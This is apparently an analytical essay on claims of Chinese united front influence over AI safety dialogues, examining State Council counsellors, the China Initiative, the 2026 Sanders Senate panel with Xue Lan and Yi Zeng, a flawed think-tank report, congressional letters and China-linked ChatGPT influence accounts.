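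A counsellor is state-linked, has accepted the Party's leadership as a condition of appointment and has a formal united front duty. The post does not make someone an employee of the United Front Work Department, and most counsellors are not Party members. Holding the post is also not evidence of instructions for a particular meeting. Counsellors are largely targets of united front work. The Party gives respected outsiders a title and access to the premier in return for their advice and public support.

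The advice can be critical. When the office opened to journalists and foreign envoys for the first time in decades, visitors heard that counsellors had had "very heated debates" and that their reports to the government included dissenting views (Zhuang, in *Top Beijing think tank The Counsellor's Office reveals the secrets*). The office chose what to show the visitors that day.

The limits on dissent are clearer in an article in 团结 (2025), or "Unity", the journal of one of the minor parties from which the government draws its counsellors. The article tells members to speak freely before the Party's leadership takes a decision, to carry it out "without discount" afterwards, and to explain it to the people they are in contact with. Its model is Sun Yueqi, a vice-chairman of the minor party, who argued in the 1980s for postponing the Three Gorges Dam but firmly supported the decision to build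 it once the leadership had made it.

If counsellors follow the same rule, what they can say at an AI safety dialogue depends on what Beijing has already decided. Opposition to American chip controls is settled policy, so a counsellor is unlikely to defend the controls to foreigners, whatever his own view. The question of which red lines a powerful AI system must not cross is still fairly open in China, so a counsellor could argue about it with officials as well as foreigners, and could take a good foreign argument directly to the premier's office.

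## Is the idea of united front work too broad to be useful here?

The Party's regulations require every Chinese university to do united front work and include most prominent academics outside the Party among its targets. By that standard, almost any dialogue with Chinese professors has some connection to the united front system, so finding a connection is little help to an organiser trying to tell an honest meeting from a thoroughly manipulated one.

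Some scholars of China think the "united front" label does more harm than good. They object that it covers too much, that no evidence can refute it, that it casts suspicion on ethnic Chinese people, and that it makes ordinary diplomacy look like a security threat.

### Does the term cover too much?

*China's United Front and Propaganda Work* (2023), a chapter for the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, covers covert interference in elections, bribery, lobbying by business councils and pressure on academics. Other writers would also include a Lunar New Year festival if the association that sponsors it has ties to a united front body. Someone who hears only that "the united front" was involved can't tell whether the activity was a crime, such as bribing a minister, or something legal, such as sponsoring a festival.

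Susan Shirk, a political scientist and former State Department official, raised this objection as a member of the working group behind the best-known American study of the subject, Diamond and Schell's *China's Influence and American Interests* (Hoover Institution, 2018). She did not dispute the study's factual research, but she wrote in *Dissenting Opinion* that only some of the activities it listed were "coercive, covert, or corrupt" and that none undermined America's democratic institutions. She argued that a long inventory mixing legitimate and illegitimate activities makes the threat look bigger than it is.

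The most developed alternative comes from *PRC Overseas Political Activities* (Chubb 2021), a study of Australia's experience that Andrew Chubb of Lancaster University wrote for the British defence institute RUSI. It divides the dangers into three groups according to what is at risk. Chubb adds that many activities in support of Beijing put none of these things at risk and are a normal use of democratic rights. His examples have plausible, though hypothetical, equivalents at an AI safety dialogue.

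| What is at risk | Chubb's example | Possible equivalent at a dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| National security, including honest elections and government decisions | A donor reportedly threatened to withdraw A$400,000 from the Labor Party over its policy on the South China Sea | A minister's AI adviser takes secret consulting fees from a Chinese company |
| Civil liberties, mainly of people with ties to China | Chinese police, sitting with a student's family, video-called her in Australia and told her to stop her activism | Police visit a researcher's parents after she criticises Beijing in a closed session |
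| Academic freedom | Universities that depend on Chinese students' fees have a reason to avoid offending Beijing | A host university takes surveillance off the agenda to protect its recruitment |

These problems need different remedies. Disclosure rules might catch the adviser, but they would not help the researcher's parents. The university's problem is partly its own budget, and blaming only the Party would leave that weakness unaddressed.

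Defenders of the term reply that the Party itself uses it and gives the work a department, staff and tasks. The Strategist's *Seeing the CCP's external influence work through Beijing's eyes* recommends studying the Party's own concepts and documents, because Western labels such as "hybrid threats" lump unlike things together and distract from the role of China's professional intelligence agencies. In The American Interest's *Will China Rule the World* (2018), a co-chair of the Hoover working group describes a vast and lavishly funded bureaucracy controlled by China's top leaders.

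They also argue that the term has to be broad because the practice is. The Asan Forum's *How Beijing Thinks About Overseas Chinese and Foreign Influence* says that Beijing can use both friendly and hostile methods toward Chinese communities abroad as part of the same policy. Chubb's own evidence gives this some support. Australia's main united front umbrella group listed 81 branches and affiliates in 2017, and two years later more than 150 groups signed its statement denouncing the protests in Hong Kong. A study of only the festivals would have missed the network's ability to mobilise groups politically.

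Both replies show that united front work is real and worth studying as a whole, but not that a particular meeting is an example of it. Chubb keeps the term, but only for what Party officials, members and agents do to win people over. The people they court are not doing united front work themselves, even if they end up agreeing with Beijing, and they might have agreed anyway. Party membership doesn't show that a meeting is united front work either, because every member formally has a duty to cultivate outsiders, and the Party has about 100 million members.

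### Could any evidence refute it?

Suppose a Chinese scientist at a dialogue supports Beijing's position on the UN. A suspicious observer will say he is promoting the official line. If he politely disagrees with Beijing, the observer may say he is building credibility to use later. If he keeps quiet, the observer may say he is under discipline. Any of these readings could be right, but if all three responses are taken to confirm the suspicion, the scientist's behaviour is no evidence for it.

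Something similar happened in Bennelong, a parliamentary seat in Sydney where more than 20% of voters are of Chinese origin. During a by-election in December 2017, Australian media suggested that Beijing was mobilising its supporters against the government. Their main evidence was an anonymous letter on the Chinese app WeChat that urged Chinese Australians to vote the government out.

Chubb found that a deputy director of the united front umbrella group apparently wrote the letter. With state backing it probably would have circulated widely, but it does not seem to have done so. The deputy director also said he had generally supported Labor since a Labor government let him stay in Australia after the 1989 massacre in Beijing. Another pro-Beijing figure, with strong ties to the Party's overseas propaganda system, publicly backed the government's candidate. Someone committed to the united front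 explanation could say that the united front was backing both sides. The government held the seat, and six months later it cited foreign interference to push through new security laws.

One newspaper's foreign editor suggested that academics who opposed those draft laws were taking part, knowingly or not, in an attack on Australia's ability to defend its sovereignty. Chubb compares this way of thinking with *Silent Contest*, a film by a Chinese military propaganda unit in which Western governments, charities and citizens subvert China whether they mean to or not. He sees close parallels between the film and *Silent Invasion*, Clive Hamilton's 2018 book on Chinese influence in Australia. In both, as Chubb reads them, whom an action helps matters more than what the person intended. He names a review by the historian David Brophy as the most thorough critique of Hamilton's book.

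Defenders of the idea can answer that good covert influence looks exactly like sincere opinion, so a demand for proof favours the most skilful operators. This is a fair point, so a lack of evidence can't clear a dialogue of suspicion, but it can't count against the dialogue either.

A critic can avoid the problem by deciding beforehand what would count as evidence for and against united front work. If finding the phrase "unilateral coercive measures" in the IDAIS statements would have made a critic more suspicious, its absence should make them a little less suspicious.

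### The cost to ethnic Chinese scientists

The Party's regulations list overseas Chinese as a target, so anyone looking for united front work abroad will tend to look first at people of Chinese origin. According to *The Diaspora and China’s Foreign Influence Activities*, host countries often see them as potential agents, while Beijing sees them as a tool. Many come from Taiwan, Hong Kong or Southeast Asia, and some are exiled dissidents. Chubb, citing the media scholars Wanning Sun and Haiqing Yu, thinks it very unlikely that Beijing could direct them as a voting bloc. Shirk feared a new Red Scare that would put all ethnic Chinese in America "under a cloud of suspicion".

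The best evidence on the harm caused by broad suspicion comes from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It was meant to fight economic espionage, trade secret theft and hacking, not united front work, so it can't show the effects of using that term. But it does show what happened when a government grouped very different cases under one country's name.

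The US Justice Department never published a full list of China Initiative cases. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 by December 2021, of which 19, or a quarter, included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Even that law covers trade secret theft that benefits no foreign government. Nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage, according to the magazine's figures as reported in The China Project's *U.S. drops ‘China Initiative’ case against MIT professor*. Many of the academics were charged with hiding Chinese jobs or funding, not with theft.

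Several of these prosecutions collapsed:

- In July 2021 prosecutors dropped five cases against Chinese researchers within two days. Earlier that month they had dropped charges against Qing Wang, who had worked for the Cleveland Clinic for 21 years, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported.
- In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee. Prosecutors had accused him of hiding a Chinese appointment to get research money from NASA.
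- In January 2022 the department dropped its case against Gang Chen of MIT, according to Tucker (2022), in *U.S. drops case against MIT professor accused of ties to China*.
- In September 2022 a judge acquitted Franklin Tao, a chemist in Kansas, of defrauding two federal agencies. Thomas (2022), in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*, notes that Tao and two other academics sentenced or cleared in part that week did not escape punishment entirely. An appeals court overturned Tao's one remaining conviction in 2024.

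The Initiative also had successes, including the conviction of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber. The figures do not prove that prosecutors were biased, and the collapsed cases are better evidence of careless charging than of racial intent. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a statistical study of earlier cases under the Economic Espionage Act, found disparities suggesting that the department was charging innocent Asian defendants more often than others, but it could not rule out that differences in who committed the crimes explained part of the disparity in charges.

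Scientists who faced no charges were affected too. In one survey cited by The China Project, over 40% of Chinese scientists in the United States felt that the government was racially profiling them, compared with about 9% of scientists of other backgrounds.

People who had run the programme came to accept much of the criticism. Andrew Lelling, who had helped create it and brought the charges against Chen, still called it sound policy but wrote that it "has drifted" and that the department should shut parts of it down, according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended it, said that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct involving China. He also insisted that prosecutors had acted on genuine security concerns and that China's government was a greater threat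 than any other (Olsen 2022, *Countering Nation-State Threats*). He continued the investigations but told his division to weigh the evidence of intent, the importance of what a researcher had concealed and the connection to national or economic security.

Similar complaints have returned. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who had defended Chen, said the United States was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Most of the new investigations had not yet led to formal charges (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*), so nobody can calculate how many were justified. Within days China's state-run Science and Technology Daily quoted Fisher in a commentary on American "bullying". It also cited an academic study showing that departures of Chinese scientists from the United States had risen by 75% after the Initiative began,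 though the pandemic and better jobs in China may explain some of the increase.

"United front work" is a better term than "Chinese influence" because it refers to a Party programme rather than a people. But Olsen, like other officials before him, also distinguished carefully between the Chinese government and people of Chinese descent, and that did not prevent the fear.

A similar fear would be particularly harmful to AI safety dialogues. The Ditchley statement differs between its English and Chinese versions, and researchers of Chinese origin in Western laboratories are among the few participants who can check both. If they stay away to protect their careers, the meetings lose some of the people most likely to notice steering.

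### When is diplomacy a threat?

Treating a matter as a security threat can bring in security agencies, which, Chubb points out, work with less public scrutiny than other parts of government. People accept this reduced scrutiny for catching spies, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a university should host a meeting.

Trying to win over influential foreigners is also normal diplomacy. Most foreign ministries invite and entertain professors in the hope that they will go home friendlier. Governments commonly use their diasporas too. In its 2017 foreign policy white paper, Australia promised to "leverage the knowledge, networks and expertise" of Australians abroad, as Chubb notes, and India's ruling party has a similar policy.

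Mattis, in *PRC Malign influence at Home and Abroad*, replies that the Party's tools go well beyond ordinary public diplomacy. Another article, from the Asan Forum, similarly distinguishes soft power, which works mainly by attraction, from putting pressure on someone's relatives. Defenders add that an activity can be harmful even when it is open and involves no secret agents. In April 2026, for example, Zambia's government abruptly cancelled RightsCon, the world's largest annual gathering of human rights advocates. Chinese officials had pressed it to do so because they feared criticism from Taiwanese participants, according to the National Endowment for Democracy (2026), an American foundation.

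The defenders are right about openness, but the harm at RightsCon came from officials silencing people, and it would have been just as great if no united front body had been involved. Chubb's analysis of protests offers a better way to sort such cases. He asks whether someone is acting for a foreign state, and whether the action stops others from expressing their views.

A Chinese professor who argues against chip controls at a dialogue on her own initiative is just taking part. If a ministry has told her to make the argument, the other participants have a right to know, but they can still listen to it. If she threatens to walk out unless the host disinvites a Taiwanese researcher, the host should refuse, whether or not anyone told her to make the threat. The case would be most serious if officials had ordered it. Critics are therefore right to object when open persuasion is treated as a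 security threat, but not when open pressure is.

### Body, task and act

Chubb attributes an action to the Party only if there is evidence that the Party directed it or gave material support. For a dialogue, material support alone is too low a bar, because a sponsor usually pays for the flights and a free ticket doesn't determine what a scientist says. A stricter rule is that anyone who calls a dialogue united front work should have evidence of three things:

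1. A body. A particular organisation in the united front system was involved, either directly or through someone it instructed or paid.
2. A task. That organisation wanted something from this dialogue, such as a participant's friendship or a sentence in the joint statement. A general duty to make friends is not enough, because it applies to every Chinese university.
3. An act. Somebody did something at or around the dialogue to carry out the task.

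Neither a participant's ancestry nor an opinion that Beijing shares is evidence of any of these. The rule's main weakness is that outsiders rarely see the second item. A claim that fails for lack of evidence may still be true, and an organiser can take precautions long before anyone could prove it.

In an invented example, a foundation holds a dialogue in Lisbon on AI accidents. An association of Chinese scientists who studied abroad pays for the Chinese participants' flights. One of those participants, Professor Lin, is a counsellor to a provincial government. The joint statement asks for "fair access to computing power" for poorer countries. A newsletter then calls the whole meeting united front work.

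The newsletter has evidence of a united front body, since the Party's regulations give such associations a united front role. It has no evidence of a task, because the association's annual plan tells members to make friends abroad but does not mention Lisbon. It has no evidence of a relevant act either, because the drafts show that a Brazilian economist proposed the sentence about computing power and that Lin wanted to shorten it. The newsletter can fairly report only that the association paid for the flights, a payment the organisers should have disclosed.

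Now suppose Lin had proposed the sentence, and a message is found in which an official of the association asked him to propose it and to report who objected. The newsletter would then have all three, at least for Lin, but agreeing with him would not make the Brazilian economist an agent.

If the foreign ministry had sent the same message without involving any united front body, Lin would still have been steering the dialogue, but the newsletter would have been wrong to call it united front work. The other participants would hardly care about the difference, because they would want to reopen discussion of the sentence either way.

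## What did the 2026 Senate panel with two Chinese AI experts show?

Most dialogues are closed, so outsiders can rarely check an accusation of state steering against what the speakers said. They can check the panel held at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026, because it was livestreamed. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont questioned two prominent Chinese experts there about whether AI threatens humanity. By late July, ten Republican members of Congress had signed letters asking the Trump administration to investigate foreign influence on AI policy. All the letters relied on a report that misdescribed the panel.

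The two experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video at 7 a.m. Beijing time. The panel lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Sanders's other guests were Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Both campaign against building superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at every task.

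A state had fewer ways to steer this panel than a typical Track II dialogue, because Sanders chose the questions and the speakers had no joint statement to draft. Beijing could still have influenced who accepted the invitation, what they said, or how Chinese institutions publicised the event afterwards.

### The guests and their critics

Both Chinese guests have ties to the state. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, which the science ministry backs, and Zeng is a member. Xue said on the panel that the committee had developed principles to guide the country's AI governance. Fox News reported that Zeng had told *TIME* magazine he was "highly involved in policymaking". Xue is also a counsellor to the State Council, an advisory post with a formal united front duty. When Sanders introduced the two men, he mentioned their committee posts, Zeng's role on a UN advisory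 body and Xue's fellowship at Brookings, but not Xue's post as counsellor.

Criticism of the panel began before the event did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI, but that Americans shouldn't "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them. Representative Pat Harrigan pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus, and complained that Sanders still wanted to give the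 Chinese "a seat at the table".

Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He said competition with China did not rule out working together to make AI safe.

Two weeks later Bessent was in Beijing, where the two governments were discussing AI guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said there that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. The trip was consistent with his earlier objection, which was to foreigners advising Americans on their own rules, but afterward it was harder to argue that Americans should not discuss AI safety with the Chinese at all.

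Sobolik's objection depends on whether the two men were speaking for the Party, and their answers are the best evidence on that.

### What Xue and Zeng said

The Pekingnology newsletter article *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a full transcript of the panel. The table sorts the two men's main points by how they relate to China's official programme.

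| Relation to official positions | Xue Lan | Yi Zeng |
|---|---|---|
| Matches them | Capacity building to narrow the "AI divide"; no US–China "AI race"; China balances innovation and safety | New Chinese rules protect children from humanlike chatbots; AI should not control nuclear weapons |
| Independent of them | Rules always lag behind technology; uncertainty about the risks hampers cooperation | AI is a "mirror" of human faults; perfectly safe AI may be impossible; people should treat animals better |
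| In tension with them | UN processes, like other international efforts, are not effective enough | Superintelligence should stop until there is evidence that it can be safe |

Xue came closest to Beijing's programme in his last answer, when he asked the United States and China to "promote capacity building in the global community". Capacity building is one of China's five distinctive demands, and few American computer scientists would have raised it. He also said it would be frightening if only "a few countries and few companies" had the most powerful tools, which is close to China's complaint about monopolies, though he accused nobody. He made these points after rejecting talk of a race and calling for joint work on safety.

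He also denied that the two countries are in an "AI race", which suits Beijing because it would like Washington to stop treating China's progress as a threat. He argued that a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries in the lead, and that the real contest is to build a model that is both good and safe. Sanders and the two Western panellists disliked the race argument at least as much. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quotes Tegmark as saying it made "absolutely no sense" to tolerate chatbots that harm children because of China. His denial therefore does little to show whether he was following an official line or agreed with the host.

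The match on the UN is weaker than critics thought. In an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", the *Washington Post* wrote that the two Chinese academics had "made the case for involving the United Nations", according to Pekingnology. Both men may well want a larger UN role, but neither argued for one on the panel. Xue listed the UN's scientific panel and its July dialogue among several international efforts, which he called "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". Zeng mentioned the UN only to recall that he had once briefed the Security Council.

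A complaint about fragmentation could also be an argument for a new body, and China founded one in Shanghai eleven weeks later. Xue did not mention it, and neither man mentioned the Global AI Governance Initiative. Both subjects would have been obvious to bring up if officials had briefed the men to promote China's programme in the Capitol.

### Zeng and superintelligence

Zeng's first answer is the hardest to reconcile with official instructions. He said he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence. His reason was that nobody has scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping such a system safe enough to avoid catastrophe. China's official programme contains no such limit, and in September state media would attack a much milder American proposal to slow down.

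He later softened this, saying that he was not against powerful AI and hoped a scientific breakthrough would one day produce a "super altruistic" superintelligence. He therefore supports a conditional stop, which is less awkward for Beijing than a permanent ban.

Like the IDAIS red lines, the stop would bind Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. Zeng is a member of the Chinese government's expert committee, and a Chinese laboratory would not want to hear a member say this in public.

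The Western panellists were much more alarmed than he was. Krueger put the risk of human extinction or something equally bad above 50% if nobody acts, and said that "we absolutely need to stop it". Tegmark put the risk of civilisation ending well above 20% if companies continue without regulation. Zeng "respectfully" disagreed with Krueger's bleak picture of the future. Without the two Chinese guests, Sanders's audience would have heard a stronger case for stopping American AI development.

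Much of what Zeng said has no obvious political use. His institute had sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for each, so he thinks AI learns its worst behaviour from people. He also cited Gödel and Turing to argue that nobody can prove an AI completely safe. That goes a little too far, because their theorems rule out a general method for checking every possible program, but someone might still prove a particular system safe. His other themes were kindness to animals and the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming.

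### What nobody asked

Sanders asked Xue whether China worries about the effects of social media and AI on children. Xue said that it did, and that recent rules were meant to ensure that online information is "accurate" and "true". In China the government decides what counts as true, and it uses the same powers to censor political speech. Nobody on the panel followed up on this, or asked about surveillance or about safety testing at Chinese companies.

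Sanders had warned that AI was undermining democracy and threatening privacy. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticizes him for inviting no advocates for either to a discussion with guests from a country that abuses human rights. This is the fairest objection to the event, and it applies mainly to Sanders, since he picked the guests and the questions.

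Sanders seems to have sent some questions in advance. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published by Xue's institute at Tsinghua University, the Institute for AI International Governance, contains what the institute calls a transcript of his exchanges with Sanders. In it, Sanders reminds Xue that he once called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room" and asks how countries can cooperate. That question does not appear in the full transcript of the event. Xue did give a very similar answer there, but he was adding to a reply by Zeng. The institute probably published his prepared notes.

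Officials can approve a written draft in advance, but any careful professor would also bring one to a live event in a second language. There is no evidence that anyone vetted this draft. If anyone did, they did not remove Xue's remark that China's system for regulating AI "still has weaknesses and problems".

The notes differ only slightly from the speech. For example, he described AI as a change people must learn to "cope with", but the word in the notes is "embrace". The institute also wrote that the scholars had "issued a joint warning", a slight exaggeration because they agreed on the danger but signed nothing. This is mild for a state university's publicity, and the institute did not present the panel as support for Chinese policy.

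### Checking the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

On 18 May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington research group, published the most detailed attack on the panel, Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Lyman describes the event as "the culmination of an influence campaign" with three parts: Chinese and Russian state media, a network of left-wing American non-profits, and donations from foreign billionaires.

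Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, funds the non-profits. One of them, Tricontinental, has argued against American chip controls for years. Lyman links Tricontinental to the panel through Xue. He writes that Xue called the controls "counterproductive" on the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in February 2025 and delivered "the same position" two months later on a Senate platform.

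This is wrong. Xue said nothing about chips or export controls on the panel, and they don't appear in his institute's version either. His closest remark was that geopolitics makes it hard for the major AI countries to design guardrails together.

Lyman also gets the timing wrong. CGTN published the interview on 20 February 2025, more than fourteen months before the panel. Lyman gives the correct date but says the interview came "less than three months" before the panel in one place and two months before it in another. Both intervals would fit an interview in February 2026, so he was probably off by a year. The error matters because it makes an old television interview look like a rehearsal for the panel.

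The word "counterproductive" is also CGTN's, from the broadcaster's summary of the interview. Lyman acknowledges this earlier in the report but then attributes the word to Xue.

Without the claim about export controls, Lyman has no specific link between the panel and Singham's network. The foreign billionaires, his third group, are mainly Swiss and British, and he connects their money to the campaign against data centres. Neither Chinese speaker mentioned data centres. Sanders had proposed his moratorium on building them a month before the panel, so the panel can't have inspired it.

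Some of Lyman's other evidence holds up better. In November 2022 Zeng wrote an article for the state-run *China Daily* opposing "the building of exclusive groups" and praising a "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi's slogans. The first phrase is close to one of the five demands in China's programme, and Zeng used it eleven months before the foreign ministry issued the Global AI Governance Initiative. He can evidently write in the official style for state media. He didn't speak that way to Sanders, perhaps because he adapted to his audience, or because nobody asked him about exclusive Western groups.

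Lyman also has a good answer to Xue's denial of a race. In 2018 Xi told his own officials that AI was a way for China "to gain the initiative in global science and technology competition", so the Chinese government does see a contest, even if its advisers say otherwise in Washington.

None of this shows that a Chinese official arranged the panel or told the speakers what to say. Xue's counsellor post is a link to the united front system, but Lyman offers no evidence that anyone gave Xue a task or that Xue carried one out. Lyman leaves it to investigators to determine whether the three groups he describes formally coordinate, and says their "convergence on a single policy outcome" is already documented. Convergence is weak evidence of coordination, since many Americans oppose data centres because of their electricity bills.

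The institute has interests of its own, having spent two years arguing that American leadership in computing infrastructure, including for AI, is essential to national security. Lyman used to direct public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company that would gain from fewer limits on data centres. He was also chief speechwriter at the Treasury for Bessent, the panel's most senior critic. His biography at the end of the report mentions both jobs. They don't make him wrong, and the errors about Xue are errors regardless of his background.

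He concedes that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate on AI safety, but he wants to keep foreign influence out of the debate until then. By the time he published, Trump and Xi had already agreed to set up a dialogue.

### The letters from Congress

Republicans took up the report within weeks, and their letters were more confident than the evidence.

On 4 June Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues wrote to FBI Director Kash Patel and the president's science advisers to ask for a briefing by 18 June on foreign efforts to stir up opposition to data centres. The letter described China and other adversaries as "engaged in a coordinated effort" to slow American AI, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. It cited Lyman's report and another from Power the Future, an energy advocacy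 group. Portuondo (2026) pointed out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that neither report establishes direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign.

The same day, reporters asked President Trump whether he was worried that China was funding the movement. He said he wasn't: "they do things to us, and we do things to them."

Senator Tom Cotton's 10 June letter to the Justice Department, *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), is the one that names the panel. In it, Cotton complained that "two of the four panelists were Chinese government affiliates" and called Tsinghua a crown jewel of China's programme for putting civilian research to military use. He also stated that "various investigations have found" that the Chinese government ultimately funds Singham's network. Lyman's source for the funding claim was a Delhi police charge sheet,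 which is only an accusation, in a case about an Indian news site. Lyman had already overstated this evidence in his conclusion, where he wrote that the payments were "judicially identified".

Representative Lance Gooden and five colleagues wrote to the department on 21 July, asking it to check whether groups campaigning on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work for foreign interests (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). They relied on Lyman's report but did not mention Sanders's panel.

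None of the letters is publicly known to have led to an inquiry into the panel. The closest related development is a federal grand jury investigation of Singham for alleged wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering, which Sen. Banks's office described in *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (2026). That investigation began before Gooden wrote, and it concerns how Singham moved money into the United States. Prosecutors had announced no charges by the end of June, according to ADN Cuba's *DOJ reportedly investigating Neville Roy Singham's funding network*.

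The *Washington Examiner* article "The US-China AI war heats up" went further than any of the letters, alleging that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" the campaign against data centres through Sanders himself.

On 11 May, Sanders cited the panel when he urged Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines", according to his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. On 3 September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He said the ban was needed because the heads of American AI companies admit they are losing control of their technology. Zeng may have helped persuade him, but a permanent ban goes beyond what Zeng had asked for and is closer to what Krueger wanted.

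### The accounts that really were covert

On the day Cotton sent his letter, OpenAI described an actual covert effort in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

Users in the first group asked in Chinese for English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Fake accounts then posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories. The users posed as Americans from various backgrounds and probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The second group made cartoons attacking American tariffs and technological dominance. Its users told ChatGPT to show Trump and leave out Xi. Their vocabulary suggested a connection to the Chinese police, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

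OpenAI found that most of the posts drew little or no visible response, though it gives no count of accounts or posts. It placed the activity in Category One on a standard scale of how far influence operations spread, meaning that it stayed on one platform and did not break out to a wider audience. Axios likewise reported in *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) that the campaigns did not appear to have been effective. OpenAI's finding of little reach is easier to believe because the company had reasons to exaggerate the threat: it needs data centres, and a related network had been spreading false stories about ChatGPT users' data.

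Madhyamam's *OpenAI flags China-origin accounts using ChatGPT to influence US tech debate* quotes the response of John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He said the Party divides Americans through "its United Front organisations and other entities". OpenAI identified no united front body behind either group, but his phrase "other entities" would cover both a contractor for provincial governments and people who write like police officers.

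The accounts are real evidence that people working for parts of the Chinese state want to stir up American opposition to data centres, but poor evidence that Beijing is promoting fear of AI catastrophe. The posts OpenAI describes are about household bills, tariffs and stolen data, not the risk that people might lose control of AI.

The covert accounts also deceived people in a way that Xue and Zeng did not. A reader on X could not know that a contractor in China was posing as a worried American householder, or that one person might be running several such accounts. People who watched the panel knew both men's names and nationalities and most of their official positions. Krueger could answer Zeng immediately, and anyone can use the transcript to show that Lyman misreported Xue.

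Speaking openly can also be far more effective than using fake accounts. The fake accounts reached almost nobody, while a cabinet secretary and the editors of a national newspaper responded to the panel. A Chinese official who wanted to influence Congress would do better with one speaker like Xue Lan than with a thousand fake accounts posing as householders. This is a good reason to examine such panels closely, but it would apply to any persuasive foreigner.

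Fake accounts and named experts also call for different remedies. A platform can remove a fake account whatever it posts, but the host of a named expert has to tell the audience about the expert's official roles and ask difficult questions. Sanders disclosed most of his guests' official roles but asked them very few difficult questions.

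## Has Beijing used other unofficial dialogues to influence foreigners?

Anyone can watch a recording of the Senate panel, but outsiders seldom learn what Chinese participants ask of foreigners in closed meetings. Three cases outside AI are partly public. Only one includes a report that Chinese participants, in this case military officers, asked for help with a particular political decision.

### The China Reform Forum

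In the early 2000s, foreigners who wanted to know what China's leaders were thinking often went to the China Reform Forum, a think tank in Beijing. In November 2003 its figurehead, a senior propaganda official named Zheng Bijian, gave a widely circulated speech on China's "peaceful rise". His message was that China did not want to challenge the American-led order. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, called it a "quasi-official policy statement", according to The National Interest's *How Spies Spread the Myth of China’s Peaceful Rise*.

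Alex Joske argues in his book *Spies and Lies* (2022) that the forum was a front for the Ministry of State Security. In a 2023 interview with The Diplomat, also titled *‘Spies and Lies’*, he says that the American embassy treated many of the forum's undercover officers as sources and quoted them in dozens of cables. The officers often told foreigners that China would "inevitably" become a democracy.

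Joske used open-source data and interviews with intelligence officers, according to The Cipher Brief's *BOOK REVIEW*. One of his clues is the address the forum gave in its government registration. An address can link an organisation to the ministry, but it can't show who wrote Zheng's speech or whether anyone in the ministry ordered it.

The forum was not the only example, which strengthens the case. In the 1980s the financier George Soros set up a fund to support Chinese civil society. According to Joske, Soros had to accept a Chinese partner organisation led by a senior ministry agent. *On the Sophisticated Intelligence Apparatus That Fooled the World*, an excerpt from Joske's book, opens in Washington in 2001, where a former American official introduced Lin Di, the head of a Chinese cultural exchange organisation, to speak to foreign policy experts.

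The law professor Julian Ku (2023), in *How China’s Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, accepts that the ministry penetrated almost every kind of high-level meeting between Americans and Chinese, but doubts that this changed American policy. When Zheng gave his speech, China was not yet pressing its claims in the South China Sea or regularly intruding around the islands it disputes with Japan. American officials were occupied with terrorism and two wars, and a peaceful China suited them. Ku thinks they would probably have believed China was peaceful without any help from spies.

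It is also unclear how much of the message was a lie. If China's leaders intended a peaceful rise in 2003 and changed course later, the officers were passing on a true message under a false identity. There is good evidence that they hid their employer, but much weaker evidence that they misrepresented the leadership's plans. Hiding their employer did some harm by itself, because a diplomat who knew he was quoting an intelligence officer would presumably have written a different cable. Zheng's own role is also uncertain. Ku calls him a ministry "asset", but Joske calls him a figurehead in the interview, and a figurehead need not know who runs the organisation.

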